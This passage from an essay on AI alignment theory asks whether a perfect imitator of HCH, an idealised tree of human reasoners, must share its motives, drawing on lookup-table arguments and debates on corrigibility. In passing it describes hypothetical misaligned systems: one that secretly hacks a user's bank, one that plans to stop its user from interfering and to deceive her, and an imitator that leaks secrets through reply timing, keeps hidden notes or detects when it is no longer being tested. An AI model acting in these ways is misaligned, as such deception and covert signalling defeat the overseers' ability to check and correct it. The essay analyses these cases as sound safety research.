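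Block's doubts are also weaker for motives than for feelings. He considers a version of his example in which the little men carry out every process that a true scientific psychology finds in people. If remembering something is storing a sentence, and one of the men has stored that sentence, he thinks we may have reason to say that the system remembers it. So his example doesn't rule out a crowd having a motive.

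William Lycan replied that the doubt comes from looking at too small a scale. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside somebody's brain, you would see molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that this was part of anyone's experience. Lycan thinks that people who watch the little men make the same mistake, noticing the parts and missing the person. Block admits that this changes one's intuitions, and he answers with a version in which a single little man does the whole job. The man reads from a table on his wall, and his attention to one column of it plays the part that the state on the card used to play. Block still doubts that the body has experiences, even with no crowd of little men to distract anyone.

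Both arguments can be adapted to HCH. A visitor who watched one copy of Hugh measuring a river would learn nothing about what the tree was doing, so the tree might have an aim even if no single person in it does. If one Hugh instead did everybody's work in turn and forgot each day's work overnight, he would have a motive every day, but it would still be unclear whether the whole series of days had one. The doubt about HCH therefore doesn't come only from the number of people.

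Cuda (1985) defends functionalism with a thought experiment about a man called Fred, whose neurons surgeons remove one at a time. A little man who knows neurophysiology takes over the job of each missing neuron, using a device that reads and changes the states of other neurons. If Fred keeps his wishes through every operation, he still has them when little men have replaced all his neurons. This is a good reply to anyone who denies that the hollow-headed body has wishes, but it doesn't carry over to HCH, because the tree didn't start as a single person whose mind could be preserved.

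Putnam tried to exclude collective minds by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can divide into parts that could each feel pain, so a swarm of bees would not count as one sufferer. A similar rule for motives would mean that HCH had none of its own. In Block's counterexample, people smaller than electrons in one region of space fly tiny ships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. A colonist there who ate food made of these ships would eventually consist mostly of ships and their crews, but would still feel pain. Block concludes that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. HCH differs from the colonist in this respect, because the people in it do all its thinking, whereas the crews only keep his chemistry going.

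### What it would take for a group to want something

Philosophers who think groups can be agents in their own right often start from a puzzle about majority votes. Suppose three doctors must decide whether to recommend a drug, and they all agree to recommend it only if it is both safe and effective.

| | Is it safe? | Does it work? | Recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
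| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the doctors vote on the recommendation, the group rejects a drug that it considers safe and effective. If they vote on the reasons and draw the conclusion from the results, it recommends a drug that two of its three members would reject. To keep its judgements consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members don't. So when people talk about what a court or a company thinks, they may mean more than the average opinion of its members. On this account, a group is an agent if it forms judgements and aims, acts on them, and deals with conflicts among them. A company can do this because it keeps minutes, has policies and employs people to notice when the two conflict.

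HCH meets some of these conditions. Hugh regularly collects reasons from copies who don't see the conclusion, so the tree can reach a conclusion that those copies would reject. He can also notice that two answers conflict and ask again. But he sees only the answers that reach him, and HCH carries nothing over from one query to the next unless the new query includes it, so any aims of its own would last for a single query.

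Interpretivists hold that the tree has a motive if the best interpretation of its answers attributes that motive to it. This could be a motive that nobody in the tree has.

### A dose that nobody wanted

Suppose a mother on a remote farm asks HCH how many millilitres of a syrup to give her six-year-old daughter, who has an infection. The label has worn off the bottle, and she has no scales. Hugh sends a question to each of three copies of himself, and mentions each time that it concerns a child's dose. Each copy knows the best estimate but moves it a little in the safe direction.

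| Question | Best estimate | Answer given | The copy's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many milligrams should she have per kilogram? | 10 | 8 | Too much could harm her |
| How many kilograms does she weigh? | 20 | 16 | She may be small for her age |
| How many milligrams are in a millilitre? | 20 | 25 | Some bottles are stronger |

Hugh works out 8 × 16 ÷ 25 and tells the mother to give 5.12 millilitres. The best estimates would have given 10 × 20 ÷ 20 = 10 millilitres. If those estimates are right, the girl receives about 5 milligrams per kilogram. Suppose the medicine works only above 7. Any one of the three margins alone would have left her with 8, which would have cured her, but the three together leave her ill.

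Everyone in the tree wanted her to recover safely, but the answer defeats that aim. Each copy meant to take off a fifth, and together they took off nearly half, so nobody got even the margin he wanted. They all erred in the same direction because they are copies of the same man and share his habit of caution.

An interpreter who saw HCH's answers to a thousand questions like this would probably say that it cared far more about avoiding overdoses than about curing children. That could be the best interpretation of the tree, even though it would be false of every person in it. The same interpretation would then be best for a perfect imitator, so the imitator would share the tree's excessive caution. So even on Dennett's view, an imitator that matches HCH is guaranteed to share only the motives that fit the tree's answers, which may not be the motives of the people in it.

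Hugh could have avoided the mistake by asking for best estimates and adding one margin himself. The tree would then have seemed to have different motives, even though Hugh's would have been exactly the same.

### Whether good intentions carry over

Alignment researchers disagree about how far the good intentions of each person carry over to the whole tree. Christiano makes the optimistic case in his 2017 post *Corrigibility*. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. A corrigible system may be slightly wrong about what its overseer wants, but it knows that the overseer would like its understanding to improve. So when it builds another system, it tries to give that system the overseer's preferences rather than its own mistaken version of them. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of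 a ravine, where small missteps correct themselves, rather than along a balance beam.

Christiano applies this to amplification. The amplified system's values may drift as it grows, but the system will try to correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility. If the starting agent is corrigible and each step preserves corrigibility, every later system is corrigible too. He describes the argument as "not at all formal", and the disputed part is the assumption that each step preserves corrigibility.

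Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He reverses Searle's Chinese room argument. If the room as a whole understands Chinese but the man inside doesn't, the man can't express his own taste in food when the room orders from a restaurant. In the same way, good people could operate the parts of a machine without their goodness affecting what it does. He thinks an agent's alignment applies only to things the agent understands.

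Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. Suppose each person lives for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He can't see how such people could invent the method except by following the steps of a program they don't understand. Even if they were free to break the rules, they wouldn't know when to, because they couldn't tell whether the system was using the method for good or ill. He is much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he believes "could do nice things". How much Hugh's goodness affects the answers may therefore depend on how long each copy has to think.

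Christiano agrees that aligned people can carry out a harmful process, and his argument doesn't assume otherwise. He thinks bad aims come from particular optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search hard for whatever scores best by some standard. He hopes to start with agents that contain no harmful search of this kind and to combine them without introducing any. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he proposes to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

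This reply deals with the general objection but makes the optimistic case depend on how people divide the work. Yudkowsky's examples show that good intentions in the parts are not enough, but not that HCH would go wrong, because people in the tree can ask for explanations and refuse to pass on what they don't understand. If they refused every time, though, the tree might never discover anything that one of them couldn't learn in a day.

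Wei Dai raised a related difficulty in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. A good translator uses knowledge that she can't put into words and that comes to her only when she reads a whole sentence. Dai suspects that a person's sense of how to be helpful works the same way. Christiano's scheme may have to divide questions into small pieces, either because the whole is too complicated for one person or because a long message could manipulate the reader. The people would then interpret requests too literally. Dai imagines asking such a system to make some money and finding that it has secretly hacked into his bank, because it didn't know that he would think this wrong.

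Christiano replies that this would be a failure of ability, and that the system would lack corrigibility only if it had hidden the theft to avoid being corrected. He expects a competent system to avoid the mistake and thinks people could recover from it anyway. A commenter called William classifies the example differently, because he thinks the system pursued a rough model of its user's morals too hard. If two people who know the scheme well can't agree whether a theft is a blunder or the result of a wrong aim, it will often be unclear what motive to attribute to a tree.

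In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned". In his example, one copy is asked "What does the user want?" and returns an approximate description. A second copy, asked which behaviour is best according to that description, may reason that the user would interfere if she saw the plan, and that the plan should therefore prevent her from interfering. Each step of his reasoning would answer the question he was asked, and he might never have met anyone who wanted to deceive her.

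Christiano's remedy is to ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room for the guess to be wrong. Similarly, anyone who asks for the fastest way to make toast should also ask about its drawbacks. Dai concluded that alignment alone doesn't survive amplification and that Christiano needed some further property that does. Christiano considered this objection reasonable but not decisive, and answered that he could either look for a stronger property or change how the people work together.

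### An answer without a motive behind it

These replies might show how to build a tree whose answers reflect its members' good intentions. But a perfect imitator must match the tree it is given, including answers like 5.12 millilitres. No one in that tree aimed at this figure or would have approved of it, so there is no motive behind it for the imitator to share. A simulator that modelled all four people would contain four sets of motives and still produce the same unintended answer.

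A better-informed imitator might work out the best estimate of 10 millilitres directly and then reduce it to 5.12 to match HCH. It would then be giving the mother an answer that it represented internally as too small to cure her daughter, which nobody in the tree does. If it acted on Hugh's wish to see the girl recover, it would say 10 and no longer match HCH.

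## Whether a system of realistic size could match without sharing structure

A lookup table would also return 5.12 millilitres as the dose for the mother to give, but nothing inside it would represent that dose as right or wrong. Arguments about such tables usually let them be any size. Some writers reply that a complete table is logically possible but could not exist in practice. If they are right, any real system that matched HCH over a wide enough range of queries would have to work out its answers somehow, so we could infer something about its internal structure from the match.

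### How long a table could keep up

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and therefore that sensible replies don't logically guarantee intelligence. But in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he argues that a very weak assumption about physics is enough to rule out the machine. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculates how long a test such a machine could pass.

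Suppose the table fills a sphere of radius r. It can then hold d · r³ bits, where d is the storage density multiplied by 4π/3 for the volume of a sphere. Written English carries about one bit of information per letter, because the preceding text usually makes the next letter easy to guess. At five letters to a word and 200 words a minute, a speaker produces

β = 5 × 200/60 ≈ 16.7 bits per second.

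In t seconds, a judge could therefore say about 2ᵝᵗ different things. The table needs a separate entry for each, and an entry takes at least one bit, so

2ᵝᵗ ≤ d · r³, and hence t ≤ log₂(d · r³)/β.

Shieber chooses assumptions that favour the table. He lets it store one bit in every cube whose sides are one Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Packing bits more densely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. He sets the radius at half of 13.8 billion light-years. The table then holds about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number is 610, and the longest test the table could cover lasts 610/16.7 ≈ 37 seconds.

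A table that size would be useless, because a signal from its edge would take billions of years to arrive. If a signal must be able to travel from the edge to the centre during the test, the table's radius in light-seconds can't exceed the length of the test in seconds. Solving t = log₂(d · t³)/β gives a maximum test length of about 27 seconds, which doesn't depend on the age or size of the universe. Work on quantum gravity suggests a stricter limit, in which the information a region can hold is at most proportional to its surface area. Using surface area instead of volume reduces the maximum to about 18 seconds.

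| Table | Longest test |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe | 36.6 seconds |
| As large as a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| As large as signals allow | 27.1 seconds |
| As large as signals allow, with the surface-area limit | 18.1 seconds |
| The size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

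Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) concludes that a memorising machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds", and that limit fits the last row better than the others.

The size of the table makes so little difference because the length of conversation it can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size. Each extra second of talk multiplies the number of entries needed by about 100,000. Shieber calculated in 2007 that even if he had underestimated the capacity of the universe by a thousand orders of magnitude, the judge would still need only about 800 words to expose the table. If the table holds one reply to each remark, we can count just the judge's words, but the conversation could then last only perhaps twice as long.

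Block imagined a region where matter is infinitely divisible, so that the tape might fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides. That is a good reply to someone who thinks such a region might exist in our universe, but it doesn't affect Block's claim that the machine is logically possible, which Shieber grants.

The same arithmetic applies to a table of HCH's answers. Eighteen seconds of speech is sixty words, so no physical table could cover every ordinary English question much longer than that. A table one mile in radius, at the more realistic density, could not even cover every nineteen-word question. It might hold answers to many short questions, but not to everything a worried mother might write about a bottle of syrup.

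### What a passed test proves

The limit is useful only if we know that a machine could handle conversations beyond those we had with it, since storing the replies to a thousand past conversations is easy. Shieber borrows a method from computer science, the *interactive proof*, in which one party convinces another by answering randomly chosen questions, with a small, calculable chance of error.

In his example, Peter claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, and not one network drawn in two ways. Victoria secretly picks one, scrambles it by moving and relabelling the points, and asks Peter which one she started with. If the networks differ, he can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled copy gives him no clue and he has to guess. His chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million, so after twenty correct answers Victoria can be almost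 certain that his claim is true, though she never sees an ordinary proof.

Shieber treats a conversation test in the same way, though as an analogy and not a formal proof. If a machine would respond sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in more than three-quarters of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16). That is about one in 500 for a hundred conversations and one in 10²⁷ for a thousand. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of all possible conversations. A table would need at least half of all the entries to do this, and halving a table shortens the conversation it can cover by only one bit, or 0.06 seconds of talk, so no table could pass if each test lasted a minute.

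The judge can reach this conclusion without a perfect match. A system that gives foolish replies in a third of all conversations could still do far better than any table of realistic size. People can therefore gather enough evidence to rule out a table, even though nobody can check a match on every query. But that evidence is weak support for any other conclusion, because a thousand random conversations would almost certainly miss a disagreement that occurs once in a million.

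Such a proof can fail if the parties don't follow the rules. Victoria's evidence won't convince anyone who doesn't trust her, since she and Peter might have agreed on the questions beforehand. In the same way, a published transcript of an impressive conversation doesn't show what a machine can do in general. Running two tests at once can also invalidate both. Shieber gives a six-line program that sends each judge's remarks to the other, so that each judge is talking to a person. Its replies are sensible, but nothing in it could count as thinking. A limit on size doesn't exclude this program, so the tester must also make sure that the machine has no outside help.

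Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument. He leaves open whether some other argument might show that a machine could pass the test without intelligence.

### McDermott's rules

McDermott doesn't rest his defence of the table on its size, but he thinks that people who use the example underestimate what they are imagining. He sets three ground rules:

- The table must be complete, with no shortcuts.
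- Nobody may fill it by acting out the conversations, because the judge would then be talking to the actors after a delay.
- Everyone must leave open the possibility that a program could model a person's mind, apart from conscious experience.

To support the demand for completeness, McDermott counts the remarks of up to 500 characters that a judge could type. With 95 characters to choose from, there are 95⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ strings. Almost all are gibberish, so he allows only remarks built from the 10,000 most common words, with a few invented words and some punctuation. This leaves about 3 × 10³⁶⁷. The observable universe contains some 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes of the Planck length, so a table of replies to even one remark would not fit in it. By these figures, a table for fifty remarks would need about 10¹⁸'³⁵⁰ entries, more than the 10¹⁷'⁵⁰⁰ he gives.

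Programming tricks that shrink the table by a factor of even a million million would make no noticeable difference to such a number. McDermott therefore thinks that anyone who shares Block's hope for a smaller table with some tricks should produce the program.

He includes the rule about models of the mind because the test concerns computers. If no program could model a person, no computer could pass, and there would be nothing to argue about. If some program could, it would be large, but closer in size to the number of connections in a brain than to 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. Under these rules, a table could arise only by chance or by mechanically converting a much smaller program that models a person.

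### The shortest possible table

Testers of real software can often use a tighter limit on a table's size than the size of the universe, since they may know how long the program is. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, works out the shortest table that could give a particular set of answers.

Suppose a tester puts D different queries to a program and gets D answers. A table that gave those answers would have 2D entries, one for each query and one for each answer. Some strings may appear more than once, so let nᵢ be the number of times that string i appears. To save space, the table can replace each string with a codeword, and can use the shortest codewords for the commonest strings, as Morse code does with letters. If the codeword for string i is lᵢ bits long, the length of the table is

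L = Σ nᵢ · lᵢ.

The codewords can't all be short, because a program reading the table must be able to tell where each one ends. This is possible only if

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1,

a condition known as the Kraft–McMillan inequality. It works like a budget. A codeword of one bit uses up half of the budget, a codeword of two bits uses a quarter, and so on. The shortest table spends the whole budget. Minimising L under this condition, by the method of Lagrange multipliers, gives

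nᵢ = λ · ln 2 · 2^(−lᵢ)

for every string, with the same constant λ. Adding these equations together gives 2D = λ · ln 2, since the nᵢ add up to 2D and the budget adds up to 1. Substituting this back gives

lᵢ = log₂(2D/nᵢ), and so L = Σ nᵢ · log₂(2D/nᵢ).

If no string appears twice, this is 2D · log₂(2D). A working table would also need instructions for decoding and searching, so L is a lower limit on its size, and any shorter program that gives all D answers is not a lookup table.

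In the tic-tac-toe example, the table contains 4,520 positions and an answer for each, or 9,040 items. Each position appears once, so together the positions need 4,520 × log₂ 9,040 ≈ 59,400 bits. The answers are squares from 1 to 9, and they add at least 4,520 bits, because each would need log₂ 2 = 1 bit even if they were all the same square. The table must therefore take up at least 63,900 bits, while the search program fits into 2,400. A tester who knew only that a program was this short could be sure that it was not a table after seeing it move correctly in about 242 different positions, because a table of that many positions would need 242 × (log₂ 484 + 1) ≈ 2,400 bits.

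Harwood recommends queries whose answers should differ widely, since varied answers take up more room in a table. For a program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits, a tester would need about 214,000 queries if every answer were different, and about 372,000 if half the answers were "yes" and half were "no".

### Mixtures of table and algorithm

Harwood's limit depends on a strict definition, under which a lookup table stores some representation of every query as well as every answer. A list of the tic-tac-toe moves alone takes only about 7,800 bits. Without storing the positions, a program could number them in a fixed order, work out the number of the current position and look up the move with that number. This program could be far smaller than the 63,900-bit limit, although most people would still call it a table.

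A commenter on the post raised a similar worry about programs that first use a formula to convert the query into a row number, and suggested that the number of different answers gives a more reliable limit on the size of any table inside the program. Harwood agreed that this would be the relevant number for ruling out tables anywhere in the program.

Another commenter thought the distinction somewhat arbitrary, because programs range from pure calculation to pure lookup, with many mixtures in between. Suppose a program has to give the square of the last digit of any whole number. It could find the last digit by calculation and then look up the square in a list of ten. Harwood wouldn't count this as a lookup table. No row in the list is specific to 3,467, since 17 and 927 use the same one, and the program gives the right answer for numbers that nobody has tried. It contains a table, but it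 also uses the fact that only the last digit matters.

A short program that gives many correct answers must use some regularity in them, but it may still rely heavily on lookup. As one commenter pointed out, almost all real programs do both.

The longest exchange was about why the difference between calculating and lookup matters. A commenter argued that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood gave the example of two AI systems that perform equally well in training, one by calculating and the other by lookup, and said it helps to know which is which because they might differ in new circumstances. The commenter replied that if they really gave the same outputs, there was no reason to care. Harwood agreed that two programs that give the same output for every conceivable input don't differ in any interesting way.

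A causal-role functionalist would reject that concession, because she thinks two systems that always give the same answers may still want different things. The exchange does clarify the purpose of the limit, which is to help a tester predict what a program will do on queries she hasn't tried. A perfect match would leave nothing of that kind to predict.

### Where the table came from

A complete table would be extraordinary for its size, and also because there are far more wrong tables than right ones. If somebody filled in the tic-tac-toe table by choosing a random legal move for each position, the chance of matching the search player in every position would be about one in 10²³⁰⁰.

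*GAZP vs. GLUT* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses this kind of improbability to argue about consciousness. Yudkowsky calculates that a giant lookup table (GLUT) for conversations of twenty remarks, each of ten words from a vocabulary of 850, would need 850²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. When a philosopher supposes that somebody's skull contains a table that perfectly imitates a human brain, he asks how anyone found that table among so many others. He calls this game "Follow-The-Improbability".

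The obvious way to get the table is to run a detailed model of a brain on every possible input and record the results. The table's statements about consciousness then come from a conscious process, much as the words from a mobile phone come from the person at the other end of the line. If somebody generates tables at random and picks one that responds like a human, whatever does the picking must know what a human would say, so it is probably conscious. If a philosopher insists that the right table turned up by chance, Yudkowsky replies that the philosopher did the picking by specifying the example.

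He doesn't conclude that the table is conscious. If someone drew the right table by luck, he thinks it would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. Block holds a similar view. He claims instead that when something talks convincingly about an inner life, there is generally an inner life somewhere in the explanation, though not necessarily inside the thing that is talking.

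One reply is that a sufficiently large computer could simulate every possible table separately. One of them would match a human being without anyone having chosen it. But anyone who wanted to show us that table would first have to find it among a vast number that produce nonsense.

The same reasoning applies to motives. A table of HCH's answers originates with Hugh, who wishes to answer well, or with a model of him. This explains why the answers are good, but it doesn't imply that the table wishes for anything, just as a mobile phone doesn't share the wishes of the person speaking through it.

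### Whether agents must have the insides of agents

Researchers in *agent foundations*, a branch of alignment research that looks for mathematical theories of agents, ask the more ambitious question of whether a system that acts like an agent must also be built like one. They call this the *agent-structure problem*. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page, last updated in March 2026, still presents it as a question.

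In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that something might have such an architecture if it has a goal and a model of the world, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He conjectured that wherever we see agent-like behaviour, we will find this architecture in the system itself, in the history that produced it or in the process that drew our attention to it. A giant lookup table is not automatically a counterexample, because the only way to find a good one may be to use an agent to search for it. A program that prints every possible table doesn't refute the conjecture either, because someone would still have to pick out the right one.

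This has the same advantage as Yudkowsky's argument and a similar drawback. When a commenter asked about a wasp that always responds to the same stimulus with the same routine, Garrabrant said he wanted his definition to be general enough to include evolution. If the search can have happened as far back as the wasp's ancestors, the claim becomes easier to defend but less informative about the wasp. The claim is too easily satisfied by imitators of HCH, because every imitator that learned from HCH's answers has Hugh in its past, whatever is going on inside it.

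In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) considers a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states. He hopes for a proof that such a system very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. He defines a search process as a separable part that takes in a description of a problem and returns a plan, and that interacts with the rest of the system only in this way. He would not accept a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts.

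In the comments, Alex Flint described an agent that would be a problem for this hope. It starts with a rough plan and, without ever deciding what the world is like, repeatedly samples several possible models of the world, weights each by how well it does as a model, and adjusts the plan slightly in light of each. Flint argued that it should eventually arrive at the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like and then plans. But searching its memory would not reveal a stored picture of the world. It would generally need more computation than the other agent, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient agents must keep modelling the world separate from planning.

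Flint also offered simpler counterexamples, such as a virus that makes a whole population cough, and a computer set up to wait a day and then take over others through a flaw in their software. Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, replied that these don't steer the world reliably. Immune systems adapt to the virus and engineers repair the flaw, whereas a system that could plan would look for another way in. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the range of circumstances considered, since a fixed script can look like an agent until something changes.

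*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) sets out the pieces that a theorem would need. A *policy* is anything that receives observations and responds with actions. Each policy interacts with every environment in a large class. The class must be varied, because a crude policy can do very well in a simple one. For instance, if every environment is a maze without loops, following the left-hand wall always works. After T steps, we keep only the policies whose performance is within ε of the ideal.

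Lookup tables could pass this test, so Altair also sets a limit, ℓ, on the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations. If each observation is a 0 or a 1, forty steps require about a trillion rows, and every further step doubles the number. The limit would exclude such tables and leave policies that choose good actions with a shorter description. No policy could do well if the limit were too low, so Altair never sets it below ℓ*, the description length of an ideal agent.

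Let S(π) measure how much agent structure a policy π has, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent. One can then write the result that Altair hopes for as

S(π) ≥ g(T, ε, ℓ), where g approaches 1 as T grows, ε shrinks to 0 and ℓ falls to ℓ*.

In words, the longer a policy has performed almost perfectly, and the shorter the policy itself is, the more agent structure it must have. Altair says this is "still not a conjecture", because nobody has defined S or most of the other terms. There might even be a class of policies that perform perfectly with no agent structure, and Altair would find a proof of that equally exciting.

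### Short programs with other goals

If somebody proved such a theorem and it applied to an imitator of HCH, we would learn that the imitator had something like a model of the world, a way of planning and some values, but not which values. Altair points out that a policy that does well by one standard may be pursuing a different standard that is similar enough.

Size limits on lookup tables leave open even more ways to match without sharing structure. One program can add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another can use the shortcut network's formula. Both fit on a single line and give the same answer for every n. Neither is a table, and a tester who knew only their lengths and answers could not tell which she had.

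Goals are just as hard to detect from a program's length. Shieber estimates that a twenty-word sentence carries about 100 bits, which is enough to state an aim quite unlike Hugh's. The reasoning that leads from such an aim to copying HCH might take no extra bits, so a perfect actor could be hardly longer than a sincere imitator. Size limits exclude complete lookup tables because those are thousands of orders of magnitude longer than other programs, but they don't help when programs of many millions of bits differ by only a few hundred.

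A compact imitator has to exploit the regularities in HCH's answers, and some of those regularities exist because of what Hugh wants. For example, he reduces a child's dose by a fifth because he is afraid of harming her. An imitator with no room to store every dose must contain something that reflects this caution, so we can infer a little from its size about how it represents Hugh's motives. But representing a motive is different from having it. A biographer who understood Hugh well could predict that he would reduce the dose and still think him foolish for doing so.

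## What a comparison of queries and answers leaves out

An imitator can contain an accurate description of Hugh's caution without being cautious, and its size doesn't show whether it is. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah looks for the difference in what a system does when its circumstances change. He supposes that the rules of tic-tac-toe are suddenly reversed, so that getting three in a row loses the game. The search player reads the rules before it works out a move, so it still plays as well as possible. The table player keeps making its old moves and loses to any half-competent opponent.

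The position used earlier shows how this happens. X has squares 1, 2 and 7, O has 4, 5 and 8, and it is X's turn. Under the reversed rules, the search player arrives at these scores:

| X's move | What can follow | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | X completes the top row and loses | −1 |
| 6 | O takes 9 and X has to lose at 3 (−1), or O takes 3 and the game is drawn (0); O prefers to win | −1 |
| 9 | O takes 3 and the game is drawn (0), or O completes the middle row at 6 and loses (+1); O prefers the draw | 0 |

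The search player plays square 9 and gets a draw. The table still lists square 3 for the string XX-OO-XO-, so it completes the top row and loses at once.

Shah thinks that when we say a system is pursuing a goal, we mean to predict what it will do in situations it hasn't met. People who worry that an AI system will stop them from switching it off are making such a prediction. This view of goals is why he has the intuition that only the search player is trying to win.

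### Putting the rules into the query

The two players matched only on positions, and the table had no way to receive the new rules. If we make the rules part of the query, we can give the table separate entries for "ordinary, XX-OO-XO-" and "reversed, XX-OO-XO-". The same positions can still arise, because the game still ends when somebody completes a line. The larger table needs 9,040 entries, fills about 180 pages, and matches the search player under both sets of rules.

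A tester could then invent more rules, for instance by counting only some of the eight lines. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose the lines, and completing one could mean winning or losing, which makes 512 sets of rules. Each set needs at most 5,920 table entries, one for every board with an empty square that could arise if no line ended the game. A table of about three million entries would cover all the sets, while the search program would need only a list of the lines that count.

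Shah's test exposes a lookup table that doesn't cover all the circumstances we try. If the table does cover them, it makes the same moves as the search player, and anyone who still thinks that only one of them wants to win needs a reason other than their moves.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn a similar idea into a formal definition. They define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses left or right. The ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

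0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse knows this, the two figures swap and the mouse goes left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Whether a system adapts to a change depends on how it learns about the change. Kenton and colleagues point out that one can tell a person, but telling is a query. If the mother with the syrup adds that her spoon holds twice as much as an ordinary one, HCH halves the number of spoonfuls, and so does every perfect imitator, including the table. The mouse could instead learn from repeated trials, but most trained systems have fixed weights and would have to be trained again. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a trained policy is generally not an agent by itself, although the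 policy together with its training process is one. They treat a thermostat in the same way, because it won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

The later definition of "functional agency" in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adds a condition that the three-million-entry table can't meet. A system must be able to produce actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that representation changes. The table responds correctly to new rules but has no representation of where moves lead. Comparing answers can't establish whether a system has such a representation, because that depends on its internal workings.

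### Time, heat and hidden signals

HCH would need millions of years to answer some questions, and people want a distilled model because it answers in seconds. A perfect match is defined only by the words, so it can exist despite this difference in speed.

Delays can carry information. Suppose an imitator gives HCH's exact words but wants to leak secrets to a confederate. It waits an even number of milliseconds before replying to send a 0, and an odd number to send a 1. At a hundred million replies a day, the confederate receives about 12.5 megabytes, or roughly two million words. A sincere imitator would give the same answers without sending anything, so the two match on every query but differ in their motives and their effects on the world. The proof that a perfect match is as safe as its target excluded such cases by assuming that a system affects the world only through its answers.

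Energy use could also differ. A model that considers before each reply whether it could safely depart from HCH may use a little more electricity than one that just answers, but so would a badly designed sincere model. A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* saw little practical reason to distinguish calculation from lookup, except for people who care about side effects such as heat.

We could include delays in the comparison by treating each answer as the words plus the time they took. This would work for two trained models, but not for HCH. The ideal HCH tree has answers but no running time, since nobody can run it, and an imitator that took as long as the people in the tree would be useless. An operator who worries about signals in the timing would do better to hold every reply until a fixed time has passed.

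### What the imitator remembers

A query includes the conversation so far but not other people's conversations. Suppose that on Monday a company director asks the imitator about a secret merger, and on Tuesday a trader asks whether to buy the company's shares. HCH starts afresh each time, so its advice to the trader doesn't depend on what the director asked. If the imitator kept notes and used them on Tuesday, its advice would no longer match HCH's.

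If the imitator kept notes and never used them, its answers would still match perfectly. It might be keeping them out of curiosity, or in the hope of an opportunity that no query could provide. Nobody could tell from its answers that the notes existed, but anyone who copied them could use them to do harm.

A developer can allow useful memory by making the imitator's notes part of the query and asking what HCH would say if Hugh had read them too. The developer can then compare the imitator and HCH on every query again. The people in the tree would also see the notes, which would make it harder for the imitator to keep them for a private purpose.

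Knowledge of the world raises a similar problem. Block considers the objection that his machine couldn't answer a question about the latest events in the Middle East as a person would if the programmers had finished the tape a year earlier. He replies that they could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, or else keep reprogramming the machine. Developers of an HCH imitator have the same choice. They can match it to a Hugh whose knowledge stops on a particular date, or they can update it, which gives them a new system that needs a new match.

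### Inputs beyond the agreed limit

Suppose a developer and a customer agree that the imitator will match HCH on every query of up to 1,000 words, and somebody then pastes in a 1,200-word letter. The agreement doesn't cover how the imitator responds to it. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood points out that a table with fewer entries than possible inputs must fail on at least one input. It might return nothing, print an error message or, as he puts it, blow up.

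The table might also give a confident answer to the wrong question. A commenter described a table that starts again from the beginning when a row number is too large. With 1,000 rows, an input numbered 1,207 would get the answer in row 207. The shortcut network, which matches the table up to the limit, might handle the long letter sensibly, while a model with a hidden aim might infer from the letter's length that it was no longer being tested.

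The problem disappears if each Hugh has only a fixed time to read, since words he never reaches can't affect HCH's answer.

Block used a similar idea to extend his machine indefinitely. Suppose human memory can't record more than two hundred years of conversation. Programmers might then be able to arrange the stored conversations in loops, so that each returns to its beginning after a thousand years. A person wouldn't notice the repetition. A being with a much better memory would find the machine intolerably repetitive, but Block thinks it would find human conversation just as repetitive.

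### Training, editing and inspection

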